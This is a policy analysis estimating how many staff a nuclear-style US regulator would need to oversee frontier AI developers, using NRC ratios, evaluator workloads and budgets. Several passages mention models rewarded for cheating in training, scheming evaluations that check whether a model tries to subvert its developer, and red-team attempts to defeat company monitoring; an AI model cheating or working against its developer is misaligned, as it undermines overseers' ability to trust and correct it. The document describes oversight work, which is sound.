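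For each training run, evaluators look for tasks that reward cheating, test checkpoints, and try to provoke the model into working against its developer. The search for faulty tasks matters because Amodei blamed incidents at Anthropic partly on poor filtering of broken training environments.

Apollo's project at OpenAI is the best guide to how long this takes. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims such a project would check:

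- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Demanding tests show no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it while in use inside the company.
- Someone would notice if the model's reasoning turned that way.

Six people working for four months put in two person-years, or 3,000 hours. The estimate includes half of that, 1,500 hours, for each run because checking the model's internal use overlaps with the daily work.

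For each release, three evaluators spend four weeks comparing the company's risk report with the evidence, repeating some of the tests and confirming that the promised safeguards are switched on. METR's October review of one section of a risk report had three authors. The four weeks are a guess, but that length is not unusual for this kind of work, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a one-month window at four developers.

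One evaluator spends three weeks each quarter trying to defeat the company's monitoring and security. A METR employee did this at Anthropic for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities.

The team also investigates two serious incidents a year, with three people spending four weeks on each. The Hugging Face investigation had less time on site. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Two team members also spend two weeks each quarter writing a public report.

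| Work | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily checks | 250 | 16 | 4,000 | 2.7 |
| Training runs | 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 3.0 |
| Releases | 8 | 480 | 3,840 | 2.6 |
| Attacks on monitoring and security | 4 | 120 | 480 | 0.3 |
| Incidents | 2 | 480 | 960 | 0.6 |
| Public reports | 4 | 160 | 640 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 14,420 | 9.6 |

A smaller programme, with one evaluator on duty, two training runs and four releases, would take 9,000 hours, or the work of exactly six people. METR's team could barely cover it if all six worked at Anthropic full time, but a long illness or a third incident would leave them too little time for the rest of the work.

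A more demanding programme could need many more people. Giving every training run the full 3,000 hours would add three. AI agents also work at night, and keeping one evaluator on duty around the clock would add another 4.5:

(8,760 − 2,000) ÷ 1,500 = 4.5

With both changes, the team would have about 17 evaluators. All these figures exclude managers, trainers, lawyers and office staff. If those were as large a share of the total as they are for the NRC's operating-reactor work, the central estimate would rise from 9.6 to:

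9.6 × 18.4 ÷ 10.7 = 16.5 people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He seems right that they could not check everything, but too pessimistic about what they could learn from a well-chosen sample. AI tools could reduce the reading, although the Hugging Face investigators' experience suggests that people would have to check the tools' work carefully.

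### Capture, secrets and scarce experts

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff, and need its goodwill to stay there, may become reluctant to criticize it. This risk is less serious for NRC resident inspectors, because the companies they inspect can't remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so a group that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

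The record so far is better than this might suggest. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and publicly concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access. This example involves only one company and one evaluator, though, and METR takes no money from developers. A consulting firm with other contracts to protect might have been less critical.

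Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, because details of how they train a model could be very valuable to a competitor. METR works with several competing developers, so a leak could be especially damaging. METR (2026) describes precautions such as restricting which software can run on its computers and letting researchers see records only from models they are authorized to access. These reduce the risk, but evaluators sometimes need the information a company most wants to protect. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a problem, so METR's right to object publicly is valuable.

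Qualified people are hard to find. Tom's Guide cites a documentary's claim that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, against more than 20,000 working on artificial general intelligence. The count must depend heavily on how AI safety work is defined, but if it is roughly right, one team of ten would take about 5 per cent of the specialists. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Sharing evaluators reduces the number of experts needed and lets them compare companies, but it also means that a blind spot at METR could weaken the oversight of both.

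Finally, AI development has no single site. A company may train a model in several data centres, run its agents in others and employ researchers in different countries. A desk at headquarters helps an evaluator meet people, but what they can see depends mostly on their account permissions. Unlike a resident inspector who finds a door locked, an evaluator may not know that a set of records exists. Access "like an employee's" is therefore hard to verify unless the company also has to provide a complete list of its models, training runs and monitoring systems.

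## What the ratios imply for overseeing AI developers

For five frontier AI developers, the NRC's figures imply anything from ten staff to more than 2,700, depending on which staff are counted and what is treated as equivalent to a reactor. An estimate based on the work required is about 250 people, with roughly 80 assigned to particular companies and 170 in a central organisation. The US government's centre for testing AI models has far fewer staff than this estimate. Its British counterpart probably has more staff than some of the simpler ratios imply, but it has no power over the companies.

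### Who wants to copy the NRC

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein names the NRC first among the precedents for a new American AI regulator. He suggests a five-member commission that could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He is unsure whether the commission should license what companies do and whether the companies should pay for it, two features that shaped the NRC's size. He doesn't suggest a staff size.

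Sunstein also doubts that Congress could still make such a commission independent of the president, because of recent Supreme Court decisions. The president could promise not to dismiss commissioners without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. The trade publication Fierce Network argues that safety-critical AI deserves safety-critical regulation, but warns that the NRC itself is losing its political independence while the government plans to cut nearly 200 of its posts. An AI regulator with the same staffing as the NRC could also lose its independence.

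David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, holds up nuclear plants as a model more than their regulator. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he calls for the kind of redundancy found at a nuclear power station, where one tired person's mistake can't cause a disaster, and says government could make this an expectation. Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, goes further than Robinson did. His essay in *The Atlantic* was about OpenAI's culture, not regulation, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* notes.

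If Robinson is right about the lack of redundancy, a ratio taken from the NRC is probably too low for AI. NRC inspectors check companies that already have several layers of protection. The same number of inspectors at a company with fewer layers would have more mistakes to catch, and each missed mistake could do more harm.

The L.A. Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) prefers a different part of the nuclear system, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created after Three Mile Island. Through INPO, experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The author, who sits on an INPO advisory board, credits this peer review with making plants safer and more profitable. It worked because the industry supplied its best experts, and the author warns that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse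 than none.

That warning applies to every ratio, since a government could fill 130 posts with people who can't do the job. But INPO works alongside the NRC, so its record is better evidence for peer review backed by a regulator than for peer review alone. The author acknowledges that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear stricter rules, and doubts that the American government can still credibly threaten them with such rules. Staff per reactor also understates how much outside checking a nuclear plant receives, because the NRC's total doesn't include INPO's reviewers.

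In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. American brokers pay for that authority, and a federal agency supervises it. The White House was reportedly reviewing a plan similar to Hassabis's.

The other model is bank supervision. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the image of NRC-style resident inspectors at AI companies "powerful but somewhat misleading". It argues that broad rights to information, continuous monitoring and staff who know one company well matter more than being stationed on site. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. Teams of that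 size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people.

The essay also suggests that nuclear power is somewhat over-regulated compared with other industries, because nuclear accidents are so dramatic. If so, the NRC's ratio could be too high even for reactors.

### How many developers there are

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Nvidia trains some models but mainly sells the chips that the others use, so it could be excluded, which would leave five.

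A law could instead define frontier developers by revenue. A threshold of $500 million a year would cover the same five companies, and probably Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia too if their own models were capable enough. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. The rule could include a large retailer with a mediocre model but would exclude a start-up with an extremely capable model and few customers.

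Counting by capability, as the LessWrong essay does, gives three to six American companies at the frontier. This definition best fits the purpose of oversight, but someone has to keep deciding which companies qualify. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the US government's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in May 2026. The centre evidently thought Microsoft worth testing, although Microsoft didn't sign the accord.

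Five frontier developers is a reasonable number for a worked example. Three would fit a strict definition based on capability, and ten would allow for new companies or a lower threshold. These counts cover only American developers, since an American regulator couldn't station people inside Chinese ones.

### How many staff each method gives

The simplest methods multiply a nuclear staffing ratio by the number of developers. The model of fixed and marginal staff starts with a fixed staff and adds eight people per developer. The fixed staff is 130 for a regulator that buys much of its expertise from outside, or about 860 for one as self-sufficient as the NRC.

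The remaining method starts from the work of overseeing AI. A team of about ten evaluators for each developer comes to 16.5 people with managers and support staff. They would need a central organisation behind them to develop tests, study new risks and compare companies. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated what such work would cost at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. It assumes about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead. If the amounts are all for staff, they imply:

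| Work | Cost | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

(The rows add up to 148 because of rounding.)

IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which adds 15 to 25 people and brings the central staff to about 170. For five developers, the total is:

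170 + 5 × 16.5 = 253

The methods give these results:

| Method | Staff for each developer | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection effort only | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Operating-reactor line | 14.5 | 44 | 73 | 145 |
| Operating-reactor line with overhead | 18.4 | 55 | 92 | 184 |
| Whole NRC, by reactor | 26 | 78 | 130 | 260 |
| Whole NRC, by site | 44.6 | 134 | 223 | 446 |
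| Whole NRC, by licensee, if each is like Constellation | 546 | 1,638 | 2,730 | 5,460 |
| Fixed and marginal staff, with bought-in expertise | 8, plus 130 fixed | 154 | 170 | 210 |
| Fixed and marginal staff, as self-sufficient as the NRC | 8, plus 862 fixed | 886 | 902 | 942 |
| Evaluator teams and central staff | 16.5, plus 170 fixed | 220 | 253 | 335 |

The whole-NRC rows use the number of staff the agency was projected to employ in 2026, while the operating-reactor rows use budgeted posts. At the budgeted ratio of 29.5 posts per reactor, the whole-NRC figure for five developers would be 148 instead of 130.

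### Why the answers differ

The figure of ten includes only the people who do the checking. Ten would be enough if another organisation already wrote the rules, built the tests, analysed incidents and acted on the findings, but no organisation with authority over American AI developers does all of this. Ten people could still learn a great deal, as METR's six may at Anthropic, but they would mostly have to rely on the companies' own tests and standards.

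The figures of 73 and 92 come closer to covering a whole regulator, but they include only about a twentieth of the NRC's research and rule-writing, even though finding out how to detect a deceptive model takes as much work for five companies as for 95.

The figure of 130 contains this error and an opposite one. About 49 of the 130 represent people who work on other things, such as hospitals, fuel plants and new reactors, or who support them. Meanwhile, if the NRC's fixed staff for operating reactors is about 860, the calculation includes only 45 of them:

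862 × 5 ÷ 95 = 45

For five developers, the two errors partly cancel out, so 130 staff isn't an absurd answer. But this is a coincidence, and the errors cancel less well for other numbers of developers. For three developers, the ratio gives 78 staff, less than half the size of the central organisation that IFP's costs imply. For ten, it gives 260, twice the figure for five, although most of the central work would be the same.

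Counting by site treats each developer as a plant with 1.7 reactors, the average. There is no particular reason to think that comparison is right, so the resulting figure of 223 staff mainly shows how much the answer changes when the unit changes slightly. Counting by licensee is worse because the result ranges from 130 staff if every developer is like Wolf Creek, with one reactor, to 2,730 if every developer is like Constellation, with 21.

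In the model with fixed and marginal staff, nearly all the uncertainty is in the fixed part. Overseeing ten developers instead of three adds 56 people, while relying on in-house expertise instead of buying it in adds more than 700. A government would therefore learn more about the size of its regulator by deciding how much research to do itself than by defining "frontier developer".

The estimate of 253 avoids most of these problems but depends on guesses about how long each task takes. Its central staff may also be the wrong size. IFP designed its estimate for a body without regulatory powers, so it leaves out most of the people who would write binding rules, investigate violations and defend decisions in court. Adding six people for a round-the-clock incident desk, five for rules and perhaps 30 investigators and lawyers would bring the total to nearly 300. But the central staff may be too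 large in other areas, because some of IFP's 39 people who monitor AI and run tests would duplicate the work of evaluators inside the companies, and others would study Chinese models.

Bank supervision gives some support to the estimate of 16.5 people per developer. The estimate is based on a list of tasks at an AI company rather than on banking, but it falls within the Federal Reserve's range of 15 to 20. This is only modest evidence, because the Federal Reserve may count support staff differently, and large banks may be more or less complicated than AI developers.

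The money is easier to put in perspective. IFP's full estimate for the centre, including computing power and contracts, is $84 million a year. Adding the evaluator teams at $350,000 a person gives:

$84 million + 83 × $350,000 = $113 million

That is about $23 million for each of five developers, more than twice the NRC's $10.2 million for each reactor. The total is close to the $109 million that Constellation alone would owe the NRC in annual fees for 2027.

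### The bodies that already exist

Congress gave CAISI's parent agency $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The NRC spends slightly more than $10 million on one average reactor. IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it includes part of a government loan.

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which implies a British budget of around $80 million. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding comparisons are consistent if Transformer included the loan.

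Staff numbers can be estimated roughly from budgets. If CAISI spends its budget in the proportions IFP recommends, $10 million pays for about 22people. If it had $15 million and spent it all on staff, it could employ about 43. AISI would then have more than 66 people in the first case and more than 129 in the second. At the first case's budget per employee, AISI's $80 million would pay for about 176 people, but AISI seems to spend more per employee than CAISI, presumably on computing power, contracts and grants.

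| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million | About $80 million |
| Rough number of staff | 20 to 45 | 70 to 180 |
| Budget for each of five developers | $2 million to $3 million | $16 million |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |

AISI's funding already exceeds the $51 million that the NRC's ratio of $10.2 million per reactor implies for five developers. Its staff probably exceeds the 73 implied by the NRC's operating-reactor staff, and may exceed the 130 implied by the whole agency's staff. CAISI's staff exceeds only the ten implied by counting inspection effort alone.

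Only some of these people test models. In IFP's plan for CAISI, at most 39 of the roughly 170 staff would run tests, because the group that runs them also studies foreign AI and threat reports. Another 70 would develop tests and standards. If AISI divides its staff in similar proportions, it has about 15 to 40 people running tests. That is three to eight for each of five developers, compared with inspection effort equal to two people's work for each reactor.

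A high ratio at AISI doesn't show that anyone oversees AI developers adequately. AISI can't require a company to hand over a model, correct a fault or delay a release, and the five developers are all American. If the NRC lost its power to inspect or shut down plants, it would have the same number of staff per reactor but would be a research institute that companies could ignore.

CAISI's recent history shows how a lack of authority can hamper a capable organisation in ways that doubling its staff would not have fixed. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical experts in Washington and seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government took them offline. Yet its results apparently had little influence on the decision. The White House removed one director after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its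 assessments. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

Staff size seems to make some difference. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger staff could explain this, but so could its closer links with other agencies or the restrictions on CAISI. By May 2026, CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total. Five developers releasing eight models each would produce 40 releases in one year.

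The European Union's AI Office is a better legal comparison because it can enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. But like the NRC, it has staff who do other work, such as promoting AI research and helping businesses adopt AI. Dividing its total staff by five would therefore count people who support start-ups as inspectors. A fair comparison would include only the staff who assess general-purpose models and enforce the rules on them, plus their share of overhead.

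American politicians have proposed a larger CAISI. The president's fiscal 2027 budget request included $27 million for it, close to the $26 million that IFP considers enough for a minimal version. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP also calculates that matching Britain's spending as a share of the national budget would take $850 million, but that comparison is a poor guide to staffing because the size of a country's budget has little to do with how many developers it must oversee.

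### What to count instead of a reactor

The ratios so far count each developer as one reactor. Other units give very different results. The table uses the earlier assumptions of three major training runs and eight releases a year for each developer. It also uses a guess that each developer has four models in use and runs them in 20 data centres.

| Unit | Number for five developers | Staff at 26 each | Inspection effort at 2 each |
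|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | 130 | 10 |
| Major training run | 15 | 390 | 30 |
| Model in use | 20 | 520 | 40 |
| Release | 40 | 1,040 | 80 |
| Data centre | 100 | 2,600 | 200 |

The data centre is the worst unit to use in place of the reactor, though it looks most like one, because a second data centre running the same model raises hardly any new questions about how that model behaves. It does add a place from which someone could steal the model. A regulator worried mainly about theft might therefore need security inspectors in proportion to the number of data centres, though far fewer than 26 for each.

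Counting models poses a different problem. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues that models are a poor target for regulation because a powerful AI system now combines several of them with other software and hardware. A model that seems harmless alone may be dangerous as part of a system. Companies can also easily change the count by merging two models or giving a minor update a new name.

Releases are easier to identify but come too late, since a company may already be using the model internally. If staffing depended on releases, a company that did not release its most capable model would get less oversight.

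The training run is the closest match to a reactor as a source of danger, since a model can acquire harmful tendencies during training. But a run may last only weeks, while a reactor operates for decades, so a regulator can't hire a team for each run and dismiss it afterwards.

In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment proposed that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Reddy, writing about AI liability and insurance, makes the same argument by analogy with nuclear power, where regulation targets licensed operators rather than individual components. A developer outlasts its models, can be legally responsible for all of them, and makes the decisions about security and internal use that matter before any release.

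Counting developers still has the same weakness as counting nuclear licensees, because a merger would halve the number of companies without halving the work. It also gives a company with one training run a year as many staff as a company with ten. The best solution is for the law to apply to developers and for the regulator to assign staff according to training runs, releases and incidents. The estimate of 253 takes this approach, because nearly 60 per cent of each evaluator team's hours depend on how much the company trains and releases, and most of the rest go to daily monitoring.

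Those shares need checking if a company is unusual. For a developer with one training run and two releases a year, the same method gives 8,540 hours, or 5.7 evaluators instead of 9.6. A developer with ten runs and 20 releases a year would need about 20 evaluators.

### Frequent updates and licence amendments

Nuclear plants change too, and the NRC reviews many of the changes. Companies submit 4.8 amendment requests a year for each reactor, and an average review takes the NRC less than 300 hours. At 290 hours each, five reactors need:

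5 × 4.8 × 290 ÷ 1,500 = 4.6 reviewers

AI developers change their products much more often. Besides releasing new models, they adjust existing ones, rewrite the instructions given to them, connect them to new tools and alter the safeguards around them. Suppose each developer made one significant change a week and the regulator reviewed every one as thoroughly as a licence amendment:

5 × 52 × 290 ÷ 1,500 = 50 reviewers

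Adding fifty people to a staff of 253 would be a large increase, but an affordable one. The delay from reviews would be harder to accept. A 290-hour review would take one person more than seven weeks, so finishing it within a week would require seven or eight people. More people wouldn't speed up some tests, because evaluators have to wait for results before deciding what to try next. The NRC had 310 open amendment reviews at the end of June 2026. For an AI company, a similar backlog would mean dozens of changes waiting while it prepared more.

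The NRC keeps its workload manageable partly by letting companies make many changes without permission. Section 50.59 of its regulations allows this if, among other conditions, the change doesn't increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. The company records its reasoning, and inspectors can check it later. If an AI regulator used a similar rule and one change in ten needed approval, each developer would submit about five requests a year, almost the same as the number submitted per reactor.

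Such a rule depends on telling small changes from large ones. Nuclear engineers can usually calculate how a different pump would affect the chance of core damage. AI developers have no equally reliable way to predict how a little extra training will affect a model's behaviour, so they would either ask permission more often or make more mistakes about what counts as minor. An AI regulator would probably need to start with a low threshold for requiring permission and raise it as the evidence improved.

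Requiring a licence for each major new model would add much more work. The NRC's review of the Clinch River reactor was projected to take about 28,000 hours, against the 480 hours that the estimate for AI allows for checking each release. If every developer submitted one major model a year for a review as large as Clinch River's:

5 × 28,000 ÷ 1,500 = 93 reviewers

Adding managers and support staff in the same proportion as for the evaluators brings that to 160 people, which would raise the total from 253 to about 410. The answer to the question Sunstein leaves open could therefore change the total by more than the combined staff of all five evaluator teams.

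### Faster development and AI tools

The estimate of 253 assumes that developers keep training and releasing models at the same rate. If training runs, releases and serious incidents all doubled, the evaluator team at each company would grow from 9.6 to 15.8. The hours would less than double because daily checks, public reports and attempts to defeat the company's security would take about as long as before.

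AI tools could reduce the work. Much of it consists of reading, since evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed or failed because the question was faulty. Software can sort these pages and point out suspicious passages. The table shows what would happen if such tools halved the evaluators' hours but didn't affect the central staff:

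| Assumption | Evaluators for each developer | Total staff for five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 9.6 | 250 |
| Twice as many runs, releases and incidents | 15.8 | 310 |
| Tools halve the evaluators' hours | 4.8 | 210 |
| Both | 7.9 | 240 |

(The totals include support staff and are rounded to the nearest ten.)

The total changes less than the size of the teams because 170 people work centrally in every case. That number may be too low if development is faster, since a new kind of model could require new tests, and too high if tools help the teams, since software could also help the people who write the tests.

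Halving the hours would be a large improvement, but more capable models could offset some of it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only whether an AI agent had reached the right result, such as booking a flight. To find out whether it made a serious mistake along the way, evaluators have to look at every step. Agents that work longer leave longer records, so the amount to read could grow even if the number of models stayed the same.

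Evaluators' best tools would often be models made by the companies they inspect. A model might miss faults it shares with the model it is checking, especially if the same developer trained both. Evaluators could reduce this risk by using another company's model and checking a random sample by hand, but the sample has to be large enough to catch rare failures, which limits how many hours the tools can save.

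Growth could be harder to manage than the initial size. If training runs, releases and incidents doubled each year for two years and tools saved no time, the staff needed would rise from about 250 to 410, or 28 per cent a year. The NRC took five years to grow by 27 per cent when it was hiring for the reactors it expected in the 2000s. An AI regulator that hired only after the work arrived would probably fall behind, so it would have to recruit for the number of models it expected in two years and accept that the forecast might be wrong.
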